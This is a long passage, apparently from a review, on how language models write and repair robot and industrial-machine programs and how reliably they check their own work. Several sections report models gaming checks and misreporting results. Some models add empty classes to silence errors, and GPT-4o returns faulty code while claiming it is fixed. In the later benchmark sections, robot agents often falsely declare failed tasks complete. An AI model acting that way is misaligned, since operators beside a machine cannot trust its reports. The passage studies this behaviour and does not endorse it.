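Stating the purpose cut Disorder failures from 90 to 24. Some of those 90 are hard to attribute to the models, because an instruction to throw the rubbish does not mention a bin. Nonsense failures come mostly from weak models. GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen-turbo produced 61 of the 82 cases under the longest instruction, so this class probably matters much less today.

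In the wine bottle task, the gripper usually reached the cap, but at an angle that could not open it. Ying and colleagues trace this to the motion-planning software, which treats the gripper and the bottle each as a single point. A model can therefore choose the right target and still fail because of motion-planning code it did not write.

Ying and colleagues also tried giving the model feedback on its failed programs. After a failed run, the robot returned to its starting position, and a person saved the program. The model then received the original request, the failed program, and a description of the failure classes with advice on avoiding them. One round of feedback raised success by up to 35%, both in simulation and on a small real robot arm. They do not report a comparison with a second attempt without feedback, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback.

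### Taking away the designer's functions

Supplied functions can also make a model look better than it is. Early Code-as-Policy systems often provided functions such as `stack_objs_in_order()`, which does most of a stacking task in one call. In CaP-X, published in March 2026, Fu and colleagues measured how much such functions contribute by removing them. They tested 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on seven simulated tasks, such as lifting a cube, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms. Each model wrote a single program per trial, with no feedback, at four levels of help:

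| Level | Object positions | Functions | Examples of their use |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Exact, from the simulator | High-level | No |
| S2 | Estimated from camera images | High-level | No |
| S3 | Estimated from camera images | Low-level | Yes |
| S4 | Estimated from camera images | Low-level | No |

Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4. The step from S1 to S2 only makes the robot's perception less accurate. The step from S2 to S3 is a better test of domain knowledge, because the program can no longer call `sample_grasp_pose("red cube")`. It has to take an image, separate the cube from the background, request possible grips from a planner, choose one, convert it from the camera's coordinates to the robot's, and solve for the joint angles. The high-level function already contains a roboticist's solution to each of these tasks.

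Both levels use the same models, tasks and programming language, so if success falls when the function is removed, some of the earlier success came from the designer's knowledge, which the models could not fully replace. The measurement is imperfect because low-level programs are longer, which leaves more room for ordinary coding errors. Programs crashed more often at the lower levels, but Fu and colleagues found that this explained only part of the fall. Adding examples of how to call the low-level functions helped almost every model, even though the prompt already described those functions.

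No model matched the human-written programs, which succeeded 88.5% of the time. The comparison favours the humans, though, because they could test and debug their programs first, while each model had one attempt. Seven of the researchers, each with at least two years of robotics experience, wrote the human programs. A program for stacking cubes took them a few hours, while one for inserting a peg or passing an object between two arms took two to three weeks.

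The models recovered much of their lost performance when given feedback. The team's agent, CaP-Agent0, uses only low-level functions, but after each program it receives a text description of what changed in the scene. It also combines several draft programs into one and has a library of nine helper functions, which Gemini 3 Pro collected from successful programs the models had written earlier. One helper picks a grip that approaches from directly above, a sensible rule for objects on a table. The models therefore already had some of the designer's knowledge but did not use it reliably.

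In 100 trials per task, one version of CaP-Agent0 lifted the cube 97 times, stacked it 98 times and wiped up the spill every time. It passed the object between the two arms only 20 times and never inserted the peg. Fu and colleagues say such programs remain brittle when a task involves close contact and needs continuous correction. The helpers came from programs for these same seven tasks, so they may be less useful on other tasks.

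### Practising in a simulator

Newer models have closed most of the remaining gap on some simulated benchmarks. *ASPIRE* (2026) describes an agent that finds the step where its robot program failed, tests a repair and saves successful repairs in a library for later tasks. The agent works from a record of every function call, with the inputs, the result and images of the scene.

One of its tests is LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves objects around or changes the instruction to see whether a robot can adapt. CaP-Agent0 had averaged between 12% and 26% on the parts Fu and colleagues tried. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which a coding agent with example programs but no feedback reached 14%. Adding the call records and the library raised this to 62%, and a search over many versions of the program raised it to 72%. The experiment added the records and library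 at the same time, so it cannot show which helped more.

The choice of model matters at least as much. *Predictive Code Worlds* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2026) gives ASPIRE's results with three successive versions of Claude. The Robosuite column covers seven tasks in the simulator CaP-X used for its main tests.

| Model | LIBERO-PRO, 80 tasks | Robosuite, 7 tasks | Development cost per LIBERO-PRO task |
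|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7% | 81.0% | $92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.5% | 98.9% | $50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.8% | 100.0% | $15 |

These scores were measured after practice, unlike those for single attempts in CaP-X. ASPIRE revises its program while practising on some versions of a task, and is then tested on versions it has not seen. This is closer to how an engineer works, but it requires a simulator that resembles the real job. ASPIRE has also worked on a real two-armed robot, where skills from simulation reduced the debugging effort, and it solved a Rubik's Cube.

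Weaker models benefit from writing down what they know about a task before they program the robot to do it. Wang and colleagues had a small open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash, first write code that turned camera data into named facts, such as how many metres a drawer was open, and predicted how each movement should change those facts. This raised the success rate on LIBERO-PRO from 49.4% to 78.2% with the same robot functions. Further checks and several rounds of improvement raised it to 89.4%.

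The programs still often failed when something unexpected happened. In some tests on six of the tasks, the researchers undid a step after the program had confirmed it, for example by pushing a drawer shut again. Programs with the added checks then finished the task 29% of the time, compared with 11% for programs without them.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

A simulated benchmark provides functions that already work, but someone programming a real robot must first connect a computer to it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment in which two teams of four employees, none of them robotics experts, each had to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude.

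Connecting to the robot dog was one of the hardest parts. The team without Claude believed incorrect information it found online, gave up on the easiest way to connect and eventually needed a hint. It completed six of the eight tasks. The team with Claude completed seven, and took about half as long on the tasks that both teams finished.

The team with Claude also told its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organizer grabbed the dog and switched it off before it hit anything. Anthropic attributes the mistake to human arithmetic, not to Claude. A model could make the same mistake, because the command is valid and the distance to the table is not in the code.

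Before the experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 had tried the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 in *Project Fetch*. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the commands, but did not help with the programming.

Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds to do the four tasks that both human teams completed. The team that used Claude took 181 minutes, and the other team took 361. Opus 4.7 also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude (1,045 lines against 10,309), and much of it worked the first time. The human times come from only two teams of non-experts, so the exact ratio means little, but Opus 4.7 is clearly better at this than Opus 4.1, which could not complete the first step.

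Opus 4.7 still could not bring the ball back to the start. It moved the robot dog behind the ball and knocked the ball in the right direction, but with too little control. People using a handheld controller had done this after some practice, by watching where the ball rolled and adjusting the next push. Neither team had managed to write a program that did it, although a researcher with more robotics experience later did.

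The tasks that Opus 4.7 completed, such as reading the camera and detecting the ball, are mostly software problems. Steering the ball requires a program that keeps correcting for how the ball responds. Ilie and colleagues expect current models could do it with more time and better supporting software.

### Agents that write tools for other agents

A robot can respond better to surprises if the model looks at the scene after each movement, but consulting the model about every small motion is slow. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou et al., 2026) divides the work between two agents. A programming agent, usually Claude Fable 5.1, writes tools that each carry out a complete motion, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. A second agent chooses a tool, sees the result and chooses the next one.

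The September 2026 study used five simulated tasks: pouring liquid, pouring balls, folding clothes, swapping blocks and stacking blocks. It tested four models as the second agent, with five attempts at each task. Two of them, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also tried a third method, in which they inspected the scene and then wrote one program that used the tools from start to finish.

| Method | Models | Successes |
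|---|---|---|
| Model sets each gripper position | All four | 18 of 100 |
| Model chooses a tool after each result | All four | 53 of 100 |
| Model writes the whole program in advance | GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 | 12 of 50 |
| Model chooses a tool after each result | GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 | 28 of 50 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same models and tools. The advance programs could react to the tools' output, but only in ways written into them beforehand, and they succeeded less than half as often. The block-swapping task accounts for much of the difference, but without it the advance programs still succeeded in only 11 of 40 attempts, compared with 19.

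People still supplied some of the domain knowledge. The first version of the pick-and-place tool would not pick up a shirt because it treated the shirt as a large rigid object. Guided by one of the researchers, the programming agent revised the tool seven times. The final version can pinch cloth, move both arms together and release the cloth above a layer that is already folded.

Even then, the four models folded the clothes in only 3 of 20 attempts. A person who chose the grip points for the same tool succeeded in 4 of 5, so the tool could do the job. In most of the failures by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the models aimed the gripper at the very tip of a sleeve, and it closed on nothing.

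Results on a real two-armed robot were better. With GPT-6 Astra choosing the tools, the robot succeeded in all ten attempts at serving hot dogs, all ten at pouring blocks, eight of ten at folding clothes and seven of ten at tossing blocks into a bowl. Ge and colleagues did not measure the time people spent guiding the programming agent, so the total saving in labour is unknown.

### ABB's own robot language

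Research robots usually accept Python, but many industrial robots use the manufacturer's own language, such as ABB's RAPID. Companies guard their production programs as trade secrets, so models are trained on little RAPID code.

Models can still make small edits to existing programs. In *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, Fares and Herbold (2025) worked with AKE Technologies, a maker of production systems that often adapts old robot programs to new projects. They prompted Llama 3.1 70B with the company's programming rules and a few examples. The model is open-weight, so a company can run it on its own hardware without sharing its code.

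The model edited simple movement routines from past projects. It changed an argument, such as the speed, correctly about 99% of the time. When allowed several attempts, it correctly inserted an instruction that shifts a position about 91% of the time. It reversed a whole routine correctly 77% to 83% of the time. Reversing a routine can take more than putting its lines in the opposite order, because the company's rules sometimes require a different type of movement or an extra instruction. A rule-based checker scored the edits, and the study does not report running the edited routines on a robot.

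Writing a new RAPID program is harder. In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) first asked a model for five programs without giving it reference material. All five had the structure of a complete program, but only one passed a check of its content. The faults in the other four included misused functions and plausible but nonexistent instructions, such as `DIRead` and `DInput` for reading a sensor.

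The researchers then supplied passages retrieved from ABB's manual and from 106 working programs from a vehicle manufacturer. The programs were useful because people describe what they want, such as picking a part from a conveyor, while the manual lists instructions and data types. With the programs added, 68% of the retrieved passages were relevant, up from 52%.

All 21 programs written with this material had a complete structure, but so did the five written without it. A closer review of ten of the new programs found problems in four, such as missing tools, excessive speed and unsafe movements. Six passes in ten looks better than the earlier one in five, but the samples are small and the two groups had different tasks. The manual seems to help most with the names and rules of the language, while errors about the robot and its surroundings remain.

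One such error appeared only when the team ran a program in RobotStudio, ABB's simulator. The program used a suction cup to place boxes on a pallet and released them at the right height for a box 100 mm tall. With a 200 mm box, that height was 60 mm below the top of the box, so the cup ended up inside the box and did not let go. Every instruction was valid RAPID, and the arm could reach every position. The simulator's data on the box's size and position enabled the model to raise the release point by 100 mm.

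In another test, the model had to build a pyramid of 14 boxes. It succeeded on the first attempt with shorter boxes, after reading their size from the simulator. With taller boxes on a different pallet, the first two attempts failed because the robot could not reach some positions. On the third, the robot placed six boxes before one of its wrist joints went out of range. The model fixed this by having the robot straighten that joint before returning to its home position. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the system reduces the need for expert setup and final supervision but does not remove it.

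## Can a model find and repair its own mistakes before the code runs?

In ABB's simulator, the model corrected its release height once it had the size of the box. A model without a simulator can still find some mistakes, such as a missing `G21`, by carefully rereading its program, but rereading won't reveal how long a gripper's jaws take to close.

### Rereading without new evidence

In early research, Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that when models reviewed their own answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, they often failed to improve them and sometimes made them worse. In 2024, Kamoi and colleagues found no earlier work in which prompting models to correct themselves this way had succeeded, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

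Olausson and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, gave models such as GPT-4 an easier coding task. The models were told that a program had failed its tests, then explained why and rewrote it. After accounting for the computation used by the extra attempts, the researchers found that repair was often only slightly better than generating more programs, and sometimes no better. The gain grew when a stronger model or a person wrote the explanation, so finding the fault seems to have been harder than fixing it.

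A review can repair wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted both effects in 29 open-weight models. If a is the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils, then:

```
change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h
```

Two of Zhang's results have the same repair rate but opposite outcomes.

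| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no questions about a text | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

The larger model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it had so many right answers that its accuracy fell overall. At the rates at which it fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones, a review raises accuracy only if fewer than about 87% of the first answers are right. The small model's first score is very low for school maths, so part of its gain may come from a second attempt at the problem rather than from spotting an error. Across all the models, reviewing lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes/no questions, but in only 10 of 28 on school maths.

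The type of task also matters. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found the largest gains where an answer is easy to check. One task was to set variables to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true. Suitable values are hard to find, but easy to check by putting them into the formula. On this task, review removed about 66% of the errors on average across five models, and it turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and turned 13.25% from right to wrong.

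Neither study tested code, but the same distinction probably applies. Checking whether every signal in a program is on a supplied list resembles checking the formula. But the model can't work out from the program whether half a second is long enough for the jaws to close, because that depends on the gripper.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model may also leave an error in its own text even when it knows enough to recognise it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates this failure from a lack of knowledge by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer is 3. The model corrects this answer when it is in the user's message but not when it is in its own reply.

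Tsui defines the blind spot by comparing how often a model reaches the right answer in each version:

```
blind spot = 1 − (share right after an error in its own reply)
                 ÷ (share right after the same error in the user's message)
```

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. Tsui measured an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Two closed models had smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

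Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The models could therefore correct many of these errors, but did not do so without the added word. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which mostly show polished answers. In five common training sets, the median example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might signal a correction. When Tsui trained a small model on 5,306 examples that do include corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

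Results are less hopeful for errors that models make by themselves. Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had made them, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to see the rest. The word "Wait" can prompt a model to check its arithmetic, but it adds no information about the machine.

All of these tests used maths, logic and factual questions, but a related bias affects code. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated changes to a program as more correct when the changes appeared to be their own.

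### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their training includes many examples of going back to fix a step. Tsui found that their blind spots are small and sometimes negative. A negative blind spot means that a model corrects its own errors slightly more often than a user's. Results from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how current models handle maths problems.

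*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections a model makes after a visible error, such as a contradiction or a failed check, from corrections it makes because of doubt alone. Reasoning models make both kinds, but other models rarely correct themselves because of doubt alone. A missing interlock leaves no visible error in the program, so a model would find it only through doubt.

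A model's written reasoning does not reliably show which mistakes it has corrected. In tests reported in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers planted errors in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 models on school maths problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the models reached the right answer while the planted error stayed in the text. An engineer who reads such reasoning could mistake a right answer for a wrong one.

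The results for code are weaker. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, gave OpenAI's o3-mini a second try at 26 programming tasks it had failed. In one version, the model received the task and its earlier reasoning. In the other, it also received a hint about the type of fault in that reasoning. The model solved one task in each version, two of the 26 in total. Xue and colleagues still call self-correction effective because the revised reasoning scored highly for logic and completeness, but the number of solved tasks is a better measure for someone who needs a working program.

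*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) tested five models on code repairs with an incorrect instruction in the prompt. The models usually classed the instruction as wrong when asked to judge it, but they made more errors when they wrote code under it. More reasoning did not improve the repairs, partly because it used up the token limit before the models wrote any code.

Gemini 3 Pro is the strongest model in any of these studies, and it gained a little from review in the tests by Stav and colleagues. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so it is unclear how well the best current models review their own code without feedback.

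### A fresh session or a second model

One easy way to reduce the blind spot might be to open a new session and give the same model only the finished program, so that it reads like someone else's work. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* on ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors, and the same model reviewed them.

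| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in the original session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| A second time in that session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Once, in a fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

Review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session, but its lead over a single review in the original session is small enough to be chance. The first version of the paper claimed this second advantage as well, but the difference was no longer significant after Song excluded a batch of results of uncertain origin. The remaining results are also hard to check because their records lack the model's raw output.

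All three kinds of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors. The fresh-session review found 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of those that depend on where the work will be used. Errors in that second group are the most similar to those caused by missing domain knowledge in a machine program.

A different model may find different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used the same 30 pieces with reviewers from other companies. One fresh review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 64 (42.7%). But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer.

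Outside reviewers also raise false alarms. In 136 cases, they flagged a feature or tool as non-existent, apparently because they did not know it. Song identified these cases by keywords and did not check them by hand. Few models know closed vendor libraries, so a reviewer might recommend deleting a call to a function that exists in one.

### What each kind of feedback can show

Feedback from outside the model can settle whether something is wrong. For the gripper program, each check covers different mistakes.

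| Check | What it can reveal | What it leaves unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | An undeclared name, or a number where the program needs text | Whether a sensor feeds `PartHeld`, and whether the wait is long enough |
| Test | A wrong output for the inputs that the tester chose | Other inputs, and mistakes in the expected output |
| Formal proof | Any possible run that breaks a stated rule, such as never lifting while `PartHeld` is off | Rules that nobody stated, and whether `PartHeld` means what the rule's writer thinks |
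| Simulator | An arm that rises before the simulated jaws have closed | Anything missing from the simulation, such as a drop in air pressure |

The checks also differ in how much they help repair the code. A compiler usually points to a line. A test gives an expected and an actual value, but the cause may be anywhere in the program. When a proof fails, the verification tool can often supply a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that leads to a violation of the property being checked. A simulator can show when each movement started and what the sensors reported at the time.

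A model can also make an error message disappear without fixing the fault. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) describes models that responded to errors in their tests by adding new classes, some of them empty, instead of correcting the tests. On a PLC, the equivalent would be declaring a variable `PartHeld` that isn't connected to a sensor. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), GPT-4o sometimes returned a faulty program unchanged, with a confident statement that the bug was fixed.

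Repeated changes can damage whatever the check does not cover. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports that programs can become less secure as GPT-4o refines them over several rounds. This happened in 28.6% of cases even when the prompt asked for stronger security. Conversely, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, cites a security method that lowered one model's pass rate on ordinary tests from 86.7% to 69.8%. An engineer who accepts a repair to a machine program should therefore rerun all the earlier checks, including those the old version passed.

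### When the tests share the mistake

Every test needs an expected result. When a model writes tests for its own faulty program, it often takes the expected result from the program.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how a model's own faulty code affects the tests it writes afterwards. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote programs for standard Python tasks, and the researchers kept those with faults that only a few of the existing tests exposed. The same model then wrote new tests for the same tasks, either later in the same conversation or in a new one that contained only the task description. Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written from the description alone.

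Both rates are low because the researchers selected faults that are hard to find. The difference appeared in all five models, with and without reasoning. Asking the models to think step by step or verify their tests did not remove it, and neither did writing more tests. With one method, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests as it did from the description alone and still found fewer faults. The tests written from the description did not trigger the faulty behaviour more often, so their advantage probably came from better expected results.

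*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a faulty Java program that compares two pieces of text stored as different types of object, which Java reports as unequal even if the text is the same. A model that read the program treated this result as intended and wrote a test that required it. The equivalent for the gripper would be a test that requires the arm to start rising half a second after the close command. The faulty program would pass this test, and a correct program that waits for the sensor might fail it.

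*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote after reading faulty code exposed the fault. Reasoning models tended to write more tests that confirmed it.

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how much it can matter when tests share a program's mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 100 programs are wrong and that independent tests catch 90% of the wrong ones, so two get through. Now suppose that for half of the wrong programs, the tests contain the same misreading of the task as the program. All 10 of those pass. The tests catch 9 of the other 10, so 11 wrong programs get through. If all 80 correct programs pass, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rises from 2 in 82 (2.4%) to 11 in 91 (12.1%).

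In general, if W programs are wrong, a share s of them have tests that repeat the mistake, and the tests catch a share d of the rest:

```
wrong programs accepted = W × (s + (1 − s) × (1 − d))
```

Improving the tests from 90% to 99% in this example only reduces the number from 11 to about 10. Reducing the share of repeated mistakes from a half to a quarter reduces it to 6.5. So it is worth having someone else write the expected results, or at least having the model write them before it sees any code. Even then, the model may misread the description the same way twice, as happened with the PLC program that waited for `X22`.

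Nobody has measured s for machine code. For basic Python tasks, *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a false-positive rate of 16.3% for the tests that Reflexion, an early self-repair system, wrote to check its own code. A false positive is a wrong program that passes the tests.

### Where repairs go wrong

*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on repairing 832 real bugs in Java programs. The models gave one response per prompt and had no tools, so the study measures single repairs, not a coding agent's repeated attempts. Some prompts contained more evidence than others.

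| What the prompt contained | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty functions only | 21.4% | 21.0% | 26.3% |
| The functions and the failing tests | 35.2% | 37.3% | 46.5% |
| The same, with a request to predict first which lines the tests run | 37.0% | 48.4% | 55.9% |

Adding the failing tests to the prompt raised the share of repairs that passed the developers' tests by 14 to 20 percentage points. With the same evidence, two of the models gained about ten more points when they had to trace the failure through the program before writing a repair, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained little.

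Cai and colleagues then examined 812 repairs by hand and classed 72.7% of them, about 590, as hallucinations. They use the word very broadly, for any repair that fails to compile, fails a test or departs from what the developers intended. Only 65 of the repairs they classed as hallucinations, or 11%, used a function, variable or other name that did not exist.

The most common fault, in 45.9% of the bad repairs, was changing a part of the program that had not caused the bug. Another 18.5% changed the relevant part in the wrong way, as the longer wait does in the gripper program. Some bad repairs passed every test, and only a comparison with the developers' own repair revealed the problem. The models' additional tests would often not have helped, because fewer than half of them failed on the faulty program and passed on the corrected one.

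### When repair works

The evidence does not support a general claim that models cannot correct themselves. That claim began as a finding about unaided review by the models of 2023, and Huang and colleagues qualified it with "Yet" at the end of their title. Since then, models have corrected most of their errors on an easily checked logic task, and reasoning models mostly no longer have the blind spot for planted errors in maths.

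Models do much better with information from a failed run. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) gave four models error messages and details of failed tests for 32 programming problems. All four solved substantially more than they had in a single attempt. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving from round to round, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini gained less. The problems were chosen because models had often failed them before, so some of the improvement could come from having more attempts.

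A failed run helps most when it narrows down the cause, and "part held: off" alone does not do that. Suppose a simulator runs the program three times and returns a log of the "part held" signal. The signal turns on after 0.4 seconds in the first run and 0.7 seconds in the second. In the third, the part is missing and the signal never turns on. The first two runs show that the closing time varies, and the third shows that no fixed wait can replace reading the sensor.

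## Do models notice when a machine has done the wrong thing?

Current models notice and repair many of their mistakes while a robot is working, but they often miss failures that are hard to see and then report that the task is done. A step can fail without producing an error message. Every function may return normally, and the arm may be exactly where the program sent it, while the part is still on the table. The model has to detect such failures from camera images and sensor readings.

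### Movements that succeed in tasks that fail

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as stacking bowls, hanging a mug on a rack and opening a microwave. The agents received colour images from three cameras, the position of each arm, and a signal showing which gripper fingers were touching something, but not what they were touching. They had no depth sensor, no list of object positions and no ready-made grasping function like those in CaP-X. An agent could command single movements or write Python programs that combined several, and it saw the results before choosing its next step. To finish, it called the function `done` and stated whether the task had succeeded. A hidden checker then determined whether it had.

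Nine combinations of model and harness made three attempts at each task from the same starting scene. Success rates ranged from 2.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 73.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which completed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 49.3% of attempts with the researchers' own harness and 45.3% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Broken code explains little of this. Only 10 of GPT-6 Astra's 2,167 programs stopped with a Python error or broke the rules of the test environment. Lyu and colleagues instead looked for the earliest physical difficulty in each of the 491 failed attempts:

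| Earliest difficulty | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the gripper reached the right place | 280 |
| No evidence that it gained and kept control of the object | 77 |
| It reached the right place but did not complete the step, or later undid it | 122 |
| Only the final gripper condition was wrong | 6 |
| Unclear | 6 |

Stronger systems tend to fail later. Most of the six weakest set-ups' failures belong in the first row, but only 8 of GPT-6 Astra's 20 failures do. The other 12 involved holding objects and placing them precisely.

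An interrupted movement can also change the scene. Robot actions stopped before completion 4,045 times, and in 2,783 of these cases the simulation had already advanced. An agent that simply repeats the command may therefore be relying on outdated information about where things are.

### How often "done" is wrong

When an attempt succeeded, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 usually said so. Their reports on failed attempts were much less reliable.

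| Outcome of failed attempts | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5, researchers' harness | Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent claimed success | 3 of 20 (15.0%) | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 11 of 41 (26.8%) |
| Agent reported failure | 14 of 20 (70.0%) | 14 of 38 (36.8%) | 12 of 41 (29.3%) |
| Attempt hit a limit before any report | 3 of 20 (15.0%) | 11 of 38 (28.9%) | 18 of 41 (43.9%) |

The last row understates how often agents falsely claim success, because an agent that runs out of time can't report a result. Among failed attempts that ended with a report, GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success in 3 of 17, and Opus 5 in about half with either harness (13 of 27 and 11 of 23).

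Someone waiting beside the machine needs to know how far to trust a report of success. Of GPT-6 Astra's 57 claims of success, 3 were false (5%). For Opus 5, 13 of 49 and 11 of 41 were false (27% in both cases).

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate for Claude and a worse one for GPT-6 Astra. On 30 other simulated tasks, 26.0% of Claude Opus 5.5's completion claims were false, as were 21.8% of GPT-6 Astra's. The agents hardly ever reported failure, so 82.1% of Opus 5.5's failed attempts and 70.9% of GPT-6 Astra's ended in a false claim. GPT-6 Astra's 70.9% is far above its 15.0% in CodeActionBench, although it ran in OpenAI's Codex both times. The tasks, sensors and instructions all differed, and no experiment has isolated the reason for the gap. A model's false-claim rate in one set-up may therefore not hold in another.

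Many of these failures were visible in images the agent already had. Bai and colleagues gave the last camera images to a model in a fresh session, and it recognised 70.2% of Opus 5.5's false claims and 80.9% of GPT-6 Astra's. The judge for GPT-6 Astra's claims was GPT-6 Astra itself, so the model recognised false claims that it had made as the agent. This resembles the blind spot for a model's own errors that Tsui measured in text. The agents also made most of their false claims without looking again before reporting, 92.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 69.7% for Opus 5.5.

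Checking each movement separately did little to help. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks after every grasp and placement, and these agreed with human judgements in 88.6% of 149 cases. When agents received the results, their success rate stayed at 73.3%, and the share of failed attempts that ended in a false claim fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%. With 60 attempts in each condition, that drop could be due to chance. A robot can grip and release every domino properly but space them so badly that the row won't fall.

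### Slips and traps

Whether retrying helps depends on the kind of failure. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish slips from traps. A slip is a small error in carrying out a sound plan, such as a grasp that misses by a few millimetres, and repeating the action may fix it. In a trap, the plan itself is wrong for the scene. In one of their tasks, a key turns only anticlockwise, so a clockwise turn hits a hard stop however carefully the agent repeats it.

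LEAF consists of 40 simulated tasks for a single robot arm, each built around at least one hidden cause of failure. The instructions state the goal but not the cause. For example, a bar may contain a weight at one end, so it tilts when the gripper lifts it by the middle, or a card may lie too flat for the fingers to pinch. Thirty-four tasks have one main cause of failure, and six longer tasks chain three.

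Each task has three versions, for a total of 120. The team tested every version with two scripted programs. One had information about the hidden cause and completed the task, which proves that the arm can do it. The other followed the obvious plan without that information and failed.

The agent sees images from two cameras and the state of the arm. It commands movements through a robot tool and can write scripts to analyse images or calculate positions. Nobody tells it whether it has succeeded until it ends the attempt or runs out of budget. If it has failed, it learns only that it failed, and can try again with its memory of what happened. In 34 of the tasks, the scene then returns to its starting state.

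| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.5% | 20.0% |

The difference between the top two models is small enough to be chance. Both noticed many of their own errors. GPT-6 Astra made a mistake and repaired it without being told in 87% of its first-attempt successes, and Opus 5.5 did so in 68%. Their success depended heavily on the type of trap. On their first attempts, the two models completed 67% to 100% of the tasks in which the gripper was misaligned, an object got disturbed or something blocked the obvious grasp. They completed only 20% of those with misleading shapes or transparent parts, and 33% of those with hidden weight, friction or weakness.

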